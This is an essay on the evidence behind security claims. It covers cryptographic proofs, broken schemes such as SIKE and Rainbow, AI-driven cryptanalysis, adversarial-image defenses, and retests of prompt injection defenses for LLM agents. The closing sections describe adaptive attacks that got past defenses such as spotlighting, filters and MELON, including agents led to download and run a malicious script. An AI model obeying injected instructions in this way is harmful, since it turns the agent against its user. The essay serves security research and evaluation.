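Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes based a broader criticism on these gaps in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004. They argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and frequently leads to confusing and misleading papers. Readers outside the field take "provably secure" as a promise about the product, but the theorem is about a model, it depends on an unproved assumption, and its bound may be loose.

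Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a security proof for the padding scheme OAEP in 1994, and standards bodies and companies adopted the scheme partly because of that proof. In 2001, Victor Shoup showed that the proof had a gap that nobody could close in general. Other researchers found a separate proof that works for RSA, so OAEP stayed in use, but their reduction is looser than the original was thought to be.

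Oded Goldreich, who helped found the theory that Koblitz and Menezes were criticizing, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006). He wrote that it felt ridiculous to have to respond to such a claim, and accused them of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding a quarter of a century of research. Ivan Damgård was more conciliatory in *A "Proof-Reading" of Some Issues in Cryptography* (2007). He thought that theorists and practitioners both tended to overlook what a proof means for a system in use, and would do better work if they thought about it more deliberately.

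OCB2 was broken a decade later, and Goldreich seems to have been right about proofs as a method, while Koblitz and Menezes were right about how people read them. Cryptographers had studied OCB2 extensively and, as Inoue and Minematsu write, widely believed it secure because of its proofs, the misplaced confidence Koblitz and Menezes had warned about. But the proof's conditions were precise enough for someone to compare them with the design and find the mismatch. A small change, with a better proof, repaired the scheme. Neither OCB2 nor OAEP justifies going back to trusting a scheme just because nobody has broken it yet.

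### When the hardness assumption fails

Even a correct proof may no longer support its conclusion if its hardness assumption turns out to be false. In October 2026, this happened with two of the best-known assumptions in fine-grained complexity, the study of exactly how fast computers can solve particular problems.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and its textbook algorithm takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. For decades, researchers found only slight speedups that left these exponents unchanged. Under the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, no algorithm could lower either exponent by any fixed amount.

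*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the underlying algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. A computer has checked the proofs of the main results.

So far the improvement has almost no practical value. The saving for 3SUM is a factor of *n*^0.0008. For a list of a billion numbers, that is less than 2%, and the algorithm's fixed overheads, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous, would far outweigh it. Even without those overheads, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the new algorithm to take half as many steps as the old one. The hypotheses are still false, because they ruled out any reduction in the exponent. These exponents are also not final. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is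 Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, lists four follow-up papers with simpler proofs and faster algorithms for 3SUM.

The evidence for the hypotheses had always been indirect. The blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reproduces an unpublished draft from two years earlier on why people believed the hypotheses. The first reason was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, though the draft describes this as "not mathematical evidence". Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried similar approaches with different algebraic identities, without success.

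A hardness assumption therefore rests partly on a record of failed attacks, as a low attack success rate does. The record for 3SUM was far better than any benchmark's, because experts had spent decades attacking that exact problem and would have become famous if they had succeeded, but it still didn't prove that the problem was hard.

### Fine-grained cryptography after the refutation

Everyday encryption does not depend on 3SUM or APSP. The proposals at risk belong to fine-grained cryptography, which requires only that breaking a scheme take moderately more work than using it. If honest users take *N* steps, a scheme might be designed to resist attackers who take fewer than *N*² steps, as Ralph Merkle's 1978 key agreement is. Researchers accept the smaller margin in the hope of relying on weaker assumptions.

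Several of these proposals rested on a relative of 3SUM called Zero-*k*-Clique, which asks for *k* points in a network whose connections have weights that add up to zero. In a network of *n* points, trying every combination takes about *n*ᵏ steps. *The Planted Orthogonal Vectors Problem* (2025) describes a key exchange protocol based on Zero-*k*-Clique, by LaVigne, Lincoln and Vassilevska Williams, as the closest anyone had come to public-key encryption from a well-understood fine-grained assumption. The new algorithm also refutes the Zero-*k*-Clique hypothesis, taking about *n*^2.9983 steps for *k* = 3.

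The refutation began when an Anthropic employee asked the model to verify and improve cryptographic schemes based on Zero-*k*-Clique. The model instead found a faster algorithm, which at first worked only on random instances, the kind these schemes use, and later on all instances.

Unlike the forgery against OCB2, none of this gives an attacker a practical way to break the key exchange. But the designers can no longer assume that nobody can improve on *n*ᵏ. They could instead assume that the problem takes *n*ᵏ⁻ᶜ steps for some small *c*, and work out how much of the security margin remains, but they would have to choose *c* without knowing how much further the algorithms will improve. A loss of 0.0017 in an exponent like this would matter little for a conventional scheme, whose best attacks take exponentially long. In fine-grained cryptography, the whole margin is a difference between exponents,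 so every such loss reduces it.

Proofs of work, puzzles that force a computer to spend a given amount of effort, are in a similar position. *New Techniques for Proving Fine-Grained Average-Case Hardness* (2020) lists them among the field's existing achievements. Researchers had built versions on 3SUM, APSP and Orthogonal Vectors, which asks whether a collection of lists of 0s and 1s contains two that never have a 1 in the same position. The versions built on 3SUM and APSP are no longer guaranteed to require the effort they were designed to require.

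The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture is still open, but it has lost its main support. Any algorithm that refuted it would also have refuted the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous assumption about the difficulty of logic puzzles, so such an algorithm seemed unlikely. Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted that hypothesis too, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. Chukhin notes that the new algorithms are not known to speed up Orthogonal Vectors.

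Researchers have started to look for replacements. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, use an older and weaker hypothesis about logic puzzles that the new algorithms do not refute. Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith (2026), in *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, look for assumptions that either make the cryptography secure or, if they fail, at least yield a faster algorithm for an important problem. They consider a function that multiplies a matrix by a secret list of *n* numbers and outputs the matrix and the result. Computing the function takes about *n*² steps, while recovering the secret means solving a system of linear equations.

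The gap between the attacker's work and the honest user's is small here as well. Recent advances in matrix multiplication, one of them by OpenAI, have reduced the number of steps needed to solve such a system to about *n*^2.25. If *n* is one million and we ignore constant factors, the attacker would need only about 32 times as many steps as the honest user.

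## SIKE and Rainbow, broken after years of public scrutiny

To build a record of failed attacks on new designs, NIST has run open competitions since the late 1990s, when it held one to choose the AES cipher. Teams submit designs with full specifications and code, outside experts attack them over several rounds, and NIST standardizes the ones it trusts most.

In 2016, NIST began a competition for encryption and signature schemes that would resist quantum computers. A large quantum computer could factor big numbers and compute discrete logarithms quickly, which would break RSA and elliptic curve cryptography. The replacements had to be based on other mathematical problems, many of them newer. Rainbow and SIKE were still in the competition at the start of 2022, and researchers broke both that year using ordinary computers.

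### Rainbow

Rainbow was a scheme for digital signatures, which show that a message came from the holder of a private key and that nobody has changed it since. Its security depended on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations at once. In the smallest version that reached the final round, the public key was a set of 64 equations in 100 unknowns. Signing a message meant finding a solution, which was easy only for the signer, who knew the hidden structure used to build the equations.

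Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed Rainbow in 2005 as a more efficient, layered version of an older scheme called Oil and Vinegar. By 2022 it was one of three signature schemes among NIST's finalists.

Rainbow had already lost some of its security margin. According to *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (Beullens, 2022), researchers found several attacks in the 2000s, progress seemed to level off after 2008, and the NIST competition revived it. One improved analysis led the designers to enlarge the system slightly for the third round. In *Improved Cryptanalysis of UOV and Rainbow*, Beullens (2020) then cut the computation needed to attack the smallest version by a factor of about a million and concluded that every third-round version fell short of NIST's requirements. The Rainbow team argued that these versions still met the requirements.

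The 2022 attack on Rainbow recovered the private key of the smallest second-round version in an average of 53 hours on a standard laptop. It repeats a computation that takes about three and a half hours and succeeds roughly one time in 15. Beullens estimated that breaking the smallest final-round version would take 256 times as much work, or about a year and a half on the same laptop. The estimated work for that version had fallen from 2¹²⁷ elementary operations to 2⁶⁹, a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁷. For the larger versions, it fell by a factor of about a million, but attacking them remained far from practical.

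The attack exploits the extra layer that Rainbow adds to Oil and Vinegar. With suitable parameters, Oil and Vinegar had withstood all attacks since 1999.

### SIKE

SIKE let two parties agree on a secret key over a public channel. It was based on SIDH, a key exchange that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. In SIDH, each party starts from a public elliptic curve, applies a secret map called an isogeny, and publishes the resulting curve. Finding an isogeny between two given curves of the kind SIDH uses is believed to be hard, even for a quantum computer.

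The two parties also have to arrive at the same secret, and the curves alone are not enough for that. Each party therefore publishes where its secret isogeny sends two particular points, so an attacker trying to break SIDH has this information as well as the curves.

Confidence in SIKE was high. In 2021, Craig Costello published *The case for SIKE: A decade of the supersingular isogeny problem*. Microsoft offered $50,000 for breaking a small version of SIKE, with numbers half as long as those in the smallest version submitted to NIST. The prize was still unclaimed in July 2022. On July 5, NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of the competition.

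On July 30, Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, showed how to compute the secret isogeny from the published information. The best general attack known before then would have taken roughly 2¹⁰⁸ steps against the smallest submitted version. Their program took about an hour on one processor core. Onuki (2022), in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, a set of slides about the attack, gives times for all four versions submitted to NIST:

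| Version | NIST security level | Time to recover the key |
|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 | 62 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | 20 hours 37 minutes |

Breaking the largest version took only 20 times as long as breaking the smallest, so longer keys would not have made the scheme secure. Sutherland (2022, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*) reported that the same code solved Microsoft's $50,000 challenge in less than five minutes. Other people could check the result quickly. Nine days after the attack paper appeared, Pope (2022, *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*) described a version of the code for free mathematical software.

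The attack relies on the extra points. It uses a theorem about higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves that Ernst Kani published in 1997, 14 years before SIDH existed. Onuki notes that the attack does not affect the plain isogeny problem, in which the attacker sees only the two curves.

Earlier papers contained partial warnings about the points, two of which Castryck and Decru (2023) list in slides for a conference talk. Galbraith, Petit, Shani and Ti had shown how to attack a party who reuses the same SIDH key, by sending altered points and watching whether the exchange still works. SIKE included a check that blocked this attack. De Quehen and six colleagues had broken variants in which, unlike in SIKE, one party's secret isogeny was much larger than the other's. Both attacks showed that the points could leak something about the secret, but neither worked against SIKE as submitted,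 so it stayed in the competition.

### What survival is worth as evidence

Surviving a competition like this is some evidence of security. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) collects the losing candidates from four NIST competitions, which covered block ciphers, hash functions, lightweight authenticated encryption and post-quantum schemes. Of these candidates, 28 reached the final round or, in the post-quantum competition, at least the third. The paper lists practical attacks on only two of the 28, SIKE and Rainbow. The 28 exclude the winners, so the failure rate among all late-round candidates is even lower. But both failures were among the 11 post-quantum schemes, which mostly rest on less familiar problems than ciphers and hash functions do.

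Age is a poor measure of how hard people have tried to break a scheme. Rainbow was 17 years old when Beullens broke it, but for about half of that time experts had made little visible progress in attacking it. The competition then gave them a reason to look again, and within a few years they had found several improvements to the attacks.

It also matters which experts looked for attacks. Isogeny researchers had studied SIDH for 11 years, but the attack needed a theorem from a neighboring field that few of them had reason to know. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, which followed soon after the first attack, reports an independent discovery of the same kind of attack. A hundred failed attempts by people with the same training are weaker evidence of security than a hundred independent attempts, much as the 629 AgentDojo cases provide less evidence than 629 independent trials would.

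The trend in the best attacks could have warned of Rainbow's break, because its security margin had been shrinking since the competition began. SIKE showed no such trend, as nobody had found anything better than the general attack on the submitted versions until the scheme collapsed.

The most useful check in both cases would have been to identify which problem had withstood years of attack. Solving the plain isogeny problem would have been enough to break SIKE, but nobody had proved that it was necessary. Years of failure on the plain problem were therefore only indirect evidence for the security of SIKE, which gave attackers extra information. Similarly, the long record of Oil and Vinegar did not cover the layer that Rainbow added.

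Designers still have good reasons to make such additions. When NIST asked for more signature schemes in 2022, many teams submitted schemes based on quadratic equations, mostly variants of Oil and Vinegar. Beullens describes the security of the original scheme as relatively well understood, but its public keys are about 43 kilobytes even at the lowest security level. Several variants add structure to shrink the keys, which again gives attackers something new to study.

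### The schemes NIST chose

On the day SIKE advanced, NIST also announced four schemes it would standardize. One, now called SLH-DSA, produces signatures using only hash functions, whose security cryptographers have studied for decades. Its signatures are large, and most applications will probably use one of the other three.

Those three, ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA and FN-DSA for signatures, are based on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking ML-KEM or ML-DSA means solving a large system of linear equations with small random errors added. Without the errors, ordinary algebra could solve it. Researchers had studied lattice problems long before the competition and had proved reductions connecting this kind of equation solving to older lattice problems.

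But these schemes also use a special case of the older problem. Their lattices have a repeating algebraic structure, which makes the schemes faster and the keys smaller. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks essentially ignore this structure. The standards therefore depend on the assumption that the structure does not help an attacker much. Most web browsers and servers already support ML-KEM, and Signal and iMessage use it.

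### AI cryptanalysis

Fluri and colleagues collected the old NIST candidates to test whether language models could break them. In each of their 191 tasks, a model reads a scheme's code and documentation and writes an attack program, which must win a security game against fresh random keys. If blind guessing would win half the time, the program must win at least 17 of 20 games, which guessing would achieve about 0.1% of the time.

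In July 2026, Fluri and colleagues reported results for five models, which had two hours per task and two attempts. Of 49 schemes with known practical attacks, the weakest model broke 32 and the strongest, Claude Mythos 5, broke 42. No model broke SIKE. When the researchers gave Mythos 5 up to 16 hours, it broke SIKE after 8.9 hours, using Castryck and Decru's attack.

These results may partly reflect what the models had read in training. As a control, Fluri and colleagues included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. Researchers had published an efficient attack on it only after the models' reported training cutoffs. That attack works when someone has used the same secret with 11 different public values. No model reproduced its main method, and the models' own simpler attacks worked with 25 values but failed with 15.

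The other 142 schemes had no published practical attack, with four exceptions that included Rainbow. The models broke 14 of these schemes at full strength. Ten of the breaks exploited bugs in the submitted code and two exploited gaps in the specification, so only two revealed flaws in the design itself:

- Two models independently found an attack on SpoC, a lightweight encryption scheme, that recovers the entire key after two encryption requests. Earlier published attacks had worked only on weakened or smaller versions.
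- Mythos 5 found an attack on KINDI, a post-quantum scheme, that exposed a false step in its proof of chosen-ciphertext security. As with OCB2, people had been able to read the proof for years.

NIST had standardized neither scheme, and both had probably received much less attention than SIKE. The models had mostly found what experts had not taken the time to look for. The absence of known attacks on a little-studied scheme is therefore even weaker evidence of security than it seems.

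AI has since made progress on better-studied problems. Later in July, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in HAWK, a candidate in NIST's newer signature competition, and in reduced versions of AES. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) reports that no production system was affected. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, one run cost about $100,000 in computing fees, and people then spent several hundred hours checking the results. A company can now buy a serious attempt at cryptanalysis, which used to require that a few specialists take an interest.

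In November, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that exploits the algebraic structure of the lattices behind NIST's standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, explains that security would grow much more slowly than expected if designers enlarged each structured component. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep these components at a fixed, small size. Breaking their smallest versions with the new algorithm would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than older attacks need. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards. CIRG expects researchers to improve the algorithm but does not yet know whether this will make the standards easier to break.

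The structure had always been the less certain part of the assumption, as the extra points were in SIKE. Anthropic reported no better attacks on lattices without that structure, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for the security of those lattices.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these flaws had always existed in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and did not immediately threaten the public. Years of withstanding human cryptanalysts may therefore be weaker evidence that a system will withstand AI.

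Human cryptanalysts seldom publish their failed attacks, so nobody knows how much effort SIKE and Rainbow withstood before they were broken. A cryptosystem's record against AI attacks could eventually be more informative, because a lab can log every attempt. CIRG asks AI labs to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

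## Image classifier defenses that failed when attacks were fitted to them

Machine learning researchers also publish defenses and try to break each other's, and between 2017 and 2020 they did so most thoroughly for image classifiers. This work includes three large retests by people who studied each defense before attacking it and explained in detail what the original tests had missed. The work is old, and the networks were tiny by current standards.

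An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers found around 2013 that the change can be too small for a person to notice.

To test a defense, researchers set a numerical limit on how much an attacker may change a picture. One common rule lets the attacker change every color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can try every permitted change, so testers run attack programs and measure the share of pictures on which the attacks fail. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this share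 is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where these failed.

### Three re-evaluations

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, each meant to flag adversarial examples so that the system can reject them. They first used an attacker who did not know a detector was present. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had reported, because the attack was stronger than the ones in the original tests. One detector had caught 99% of the pictures from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

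They then fitted an attack to each detector, and all ten failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color pictures of ten kinds of object, the changes the attacks made to the pictures remained invisible to people.

One of the ten detectors had seemed to work because it was tested on images of handwritten digits. The pixels along the edges of these images are almost always blank, and the usual attacks left faint marks there. On CIFAR-10, whose images don't have blank edges, this difference between attacked and clean images disappeared.

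In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from the ICLR 2018 conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the network, but none had a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely, leaving robust accuracies between 0% and 9%, and a seventh partly, leaving 55%. They could not push accuracy below the claimed level for the other two, both of which used adversarial training.

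By 2020, developers were testing nearly all new defenses with adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, almost all of them tested in this way, and got past every one. In one case, robust accuracy fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. They had expected another defense to hold up because its developers seemed to have "done everything right", but robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for another. Twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

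### Why the original tests misled

Most attack programs on image classifiers rely on the gradient, which measures how the classifier's error would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The program changes the picture a little in the direction that most increases the error, recalculates, and repeats. If a defense makes the gradient useless, the program fails to find a misclassified picture, and the tester records a success for the defense. But misclassified pictures still exist within the permitted distance of the original, and another search method can find them.

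Athalye and colleagues found this problem, which they call obfuscated gradients, in seven of the nine defenses they examined. Some designers had caused it by accident, for example by adding randomness or a step that rounds off the input. The designers of the defense that later fell to 0.16% caused it on purpose, by building a network whose output jumps at the smallest change to the picture.

A defense's original results sometimes showed that its testing was flawed. In its original tests, one ICLR defense kept 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access to the network, but only 67% against pictures prepared on a different network. Extra knowledge cannot make an attacker weaker, so the full-access test must have been faulty. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone. They also suggest testing with an attacker who can change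 the picture without limit. This attacker should always succeed, so any failure means that something is wrong with the attack.

Tramèr and colleagues found subtler mistakes. Some teams had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense but had not adapted it to their own. Others had set their attack a goal that did not quite match success, so even a perfect search could have missed a successful attack. The attacks that worked were simpler than those the teams had tried, and used only well-known tools. A team testing its own defense also has little reason to keep looking once its attack fails.

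### Adversarial training and standard attack suites

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, developed the version of adversarial training that withstood the 2018 retest. For each training picture, a program searches for the permitted change that most increases the network's error. The training process then adjusts the network to classify the changed picture correctly. In symbols, it looks for network weights θ that achieve

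min over θ of the average over pictures *x* of [ max over permitted changes δ of error(θ, *x* + δ) ]

A network trained this way kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, while an ordinary network falls to about zero.

The method has no proof, because no one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues describe the result as security against a "first-order adversary", one who relies on gradients. This claim assumes a limit on the attacker's method, not just on their resources as a cryptographic claim does. The protection also depends on how the designers measured distance during training. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leading CIFAR-10 models under several distance measures and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points.

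Since 2020, most researchers have tested defended image classifiers with AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings, so that researchers cannot weaken the test of their own defense by configuring it badly. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls it the standard tool of the public leaderboard RobustBench. AutoAttack is stricter than a single attack. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was 48.4% under a strong gradient attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

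AutoAttack is a much better test than a fixed list of precomputed attacks, because it computes new changes for every network and picture. But it uses the same four methods against every defense, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be fully automated. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which tests the attacks themselves. It scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result among the attacks tested, so an attack could get a perfect score and still be far from the true worst case.

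### Randomized smoothing

An attack suite can only find failures. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a limit that holds for every attack within a given distance. Their method turns any existing classifier into a new one:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
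2. Run the original classifier on every copy.
3. Return the most common answer, or abstain if the vote is too close.

Suppose the original classifier answers "cat" with probability *p* on a noisy copy. An attacker who changes the picture by a distance *d* shifts the whole cloud of possible noisy copies by *d*. If *d* is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the probability of "cat" cannot fall far, however the classifier works inside. Cohen and colleagues showed that in the worst case it falls to

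Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as this is above 1/2, which is true for every change smaller than the radius

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. A change of 0.5 could lower the probability of "cat" to 61% at worst, so the answer would still be "cat".

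The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the color values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one color value by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 color values by 8 levels each. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image can change each color value by less than one level.

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet. They limited the chance of certifying too large a radius to 0.1%. Sampling works better here than for the 629 AgentDojo cases because the defender draws the noise, which makes the samples independent, and because the theorem extends the result to untested changes.

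A certificate applies to one picture and guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a wrong answer can have a certificate too. Certified accuracy counts the pictures for which the answer is both correct and certified. On 500 ImageNet pictures, the results were:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unchanged pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
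| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Larger radii need more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate even when no one is attacking it.

### How the certificate compares with a cryptographic guarantee

The certificate is stronger than most cryptographic guarantees in one respect. It doesn't assume that some computational problem is hard to solve or that the attacker has limited computing time, so no faster algorithm could undermine it.

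But even at the smallest radius in the table, it left about half the pictures without a correct, certified answer, whereas an encryption scheme's bound covers every message. The 0.1% chance of error per picture is also far larger than a cryptographic bound such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

More importantly, real attackers do not have to stay within the radius. Someone trying to get a banned photograph past a filter can crop it, rotate it, cover part of it, or take another photograph. Cryptographic claims, by contrast, set limits on computing time and queries, which attackers do run short of. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness within a small distance a necessary but not sufficient condition. A classifier that passes this test may still fail against changes outside the radius, much as encryption that was safe from eavesdroppers could still fail against attackers who sent their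 own messages.

### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

Defenses have improved slowly since 2018. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, published up to 2024, with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from 47% for adversarial training in the 2018 retest. On unchanged pictures, it reached 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. The 30 ImageNet models averaged only 46.69% under AutoAttack, even though the attacker could change each color value by just 4 levels.

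More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10 and projected that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They estimated that matching human performance with existing methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end AI chips.

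People also scored only about 90% in a small study, because some of the attacked pictures no longer seemed to match their labels. The permitted distance therefore includes some pictures whose correct answer has changed. It also excludes many pictures that an attacker could use.

Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that networks were still far less robust than human vision. They suggest this is because a network confidently labels far too many pictures as a cat, for example, including pictures that look like noise to people. If such pictures fill almost the whole space of possible images, any photograph will be close to one of them. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets of such pictures, which fits the explanation but does not prove it.

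### Why the method does not carry over to text

Randomized smoothing needs a starting point and a limited set of changes around it. With images, the starting point might be a photograph of a cat, and the correct label stays the same when the pixels change slightly. An attacker writing a prompt injection can write anything and has no original text to stay close to. Rando and colleagues note that researchers could define a limited version of the problem for text, for example by allowing only a few changes to a sentence. This might be useful for research, but attackers could ignore the limit.

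Distance is also a less meaningful measure of change in text than in images. Changing one pixel by one color level doesn't change what an image shows, but adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction. A defender also can't add a small amount of Gaussian noise to a word. Some defenses alter the text at random, but Rando and colleagues class them as ad hoc methods whose security nobody can quantify in a well-defined way.

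Prompt injection defenses are also harder to test than image defenses. Gradients are much less useful for text, because a program cannot change a word by a tiny amount, and Rando and colleagues wrote that the best attacks on language models often came from human experts. Researchers who tested image defenses had an exact definition of success and good automated attacks, and they still overestimated one defense after another. Those who test prompt injection defenses have a less exact definition and weaker automated attacks, which may help explain why retests in 2025 and 2026 found the same pattern.

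## Prompt injection defenses retested in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, CAISI published a retest of a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released three months earlier. CAISI last updated the post in December 2025, but the model is now several generations old, and its success rates don't describe current models. The experiment still shows clearly how much a fixed list of attacks can miss, because this model was one of the most resistant of its time to AgentDojo's own attacks.

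CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of user tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office, then tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest attack included in the benchmark succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one in 81%. Since the new attacks worked on the held-back tasks, they must have exploited a general weakness of the model and not just details of the practice tasks.

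The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, although the team had developed them only in the Workspace environment. CAISI concluded that real attackers might succeed without detailed information about an agent's environment.

CAISI's 57% average covers five attacker goals with very different success rates. The agent completed the ransom attack much less often than average, but it often downloaded and ran a malicious script. That goal was one of the easier ones to achieve and also one of the most damaging, because the script could let an attacker launch further attacks from the user's computer.

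### Twelve defenses from four families

CAISI had tested a model with no added defense, but in October 2025 Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on 12 defenses that other people had published or sold. The team, which includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the work at USENIX Security in 2026. One member, Nicholas Carlini, had taken part in all three retests of image classifier defenses.

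The 12 defenses work in four ways:

- Prompting defenses change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a passage meant to prevent jailbreaks.
- Training defenses teach the model to resist, using examples of attacks. They include StruQ and Meta SecAlign, which target prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks.
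- Filters are separate detectors that check what goes into or comes out of the model. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor belong to this family.
- Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and raises an alarm if it fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the untrusted text probably caused them.

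Nasr and colleagues used the kind of attack, automated or human, that seemed most likely to work against each defense. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attack can end up exploiting flaws in the scoring program instead of getting past the defense.

These are the results on AgentDojo for eight of the defenses, all from automated attacks:

| Defense | Family | ASR, static attacks | ASR, adaptive attacks |
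|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% |

The figures for Prompt Sandwiching, the filters and MELON are for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other four defenses did no better on their own benchmarks. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Against Data Sentinel, the attacks made the model do a different task from the one it was given, with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

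PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate in the table, but it also cut the share of AgentDojo's user tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and an automated search attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). A tester who relied on the search alone would have counted the other nine as safe.

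This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario, while the search ran only once, with a limit of 800 queries. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

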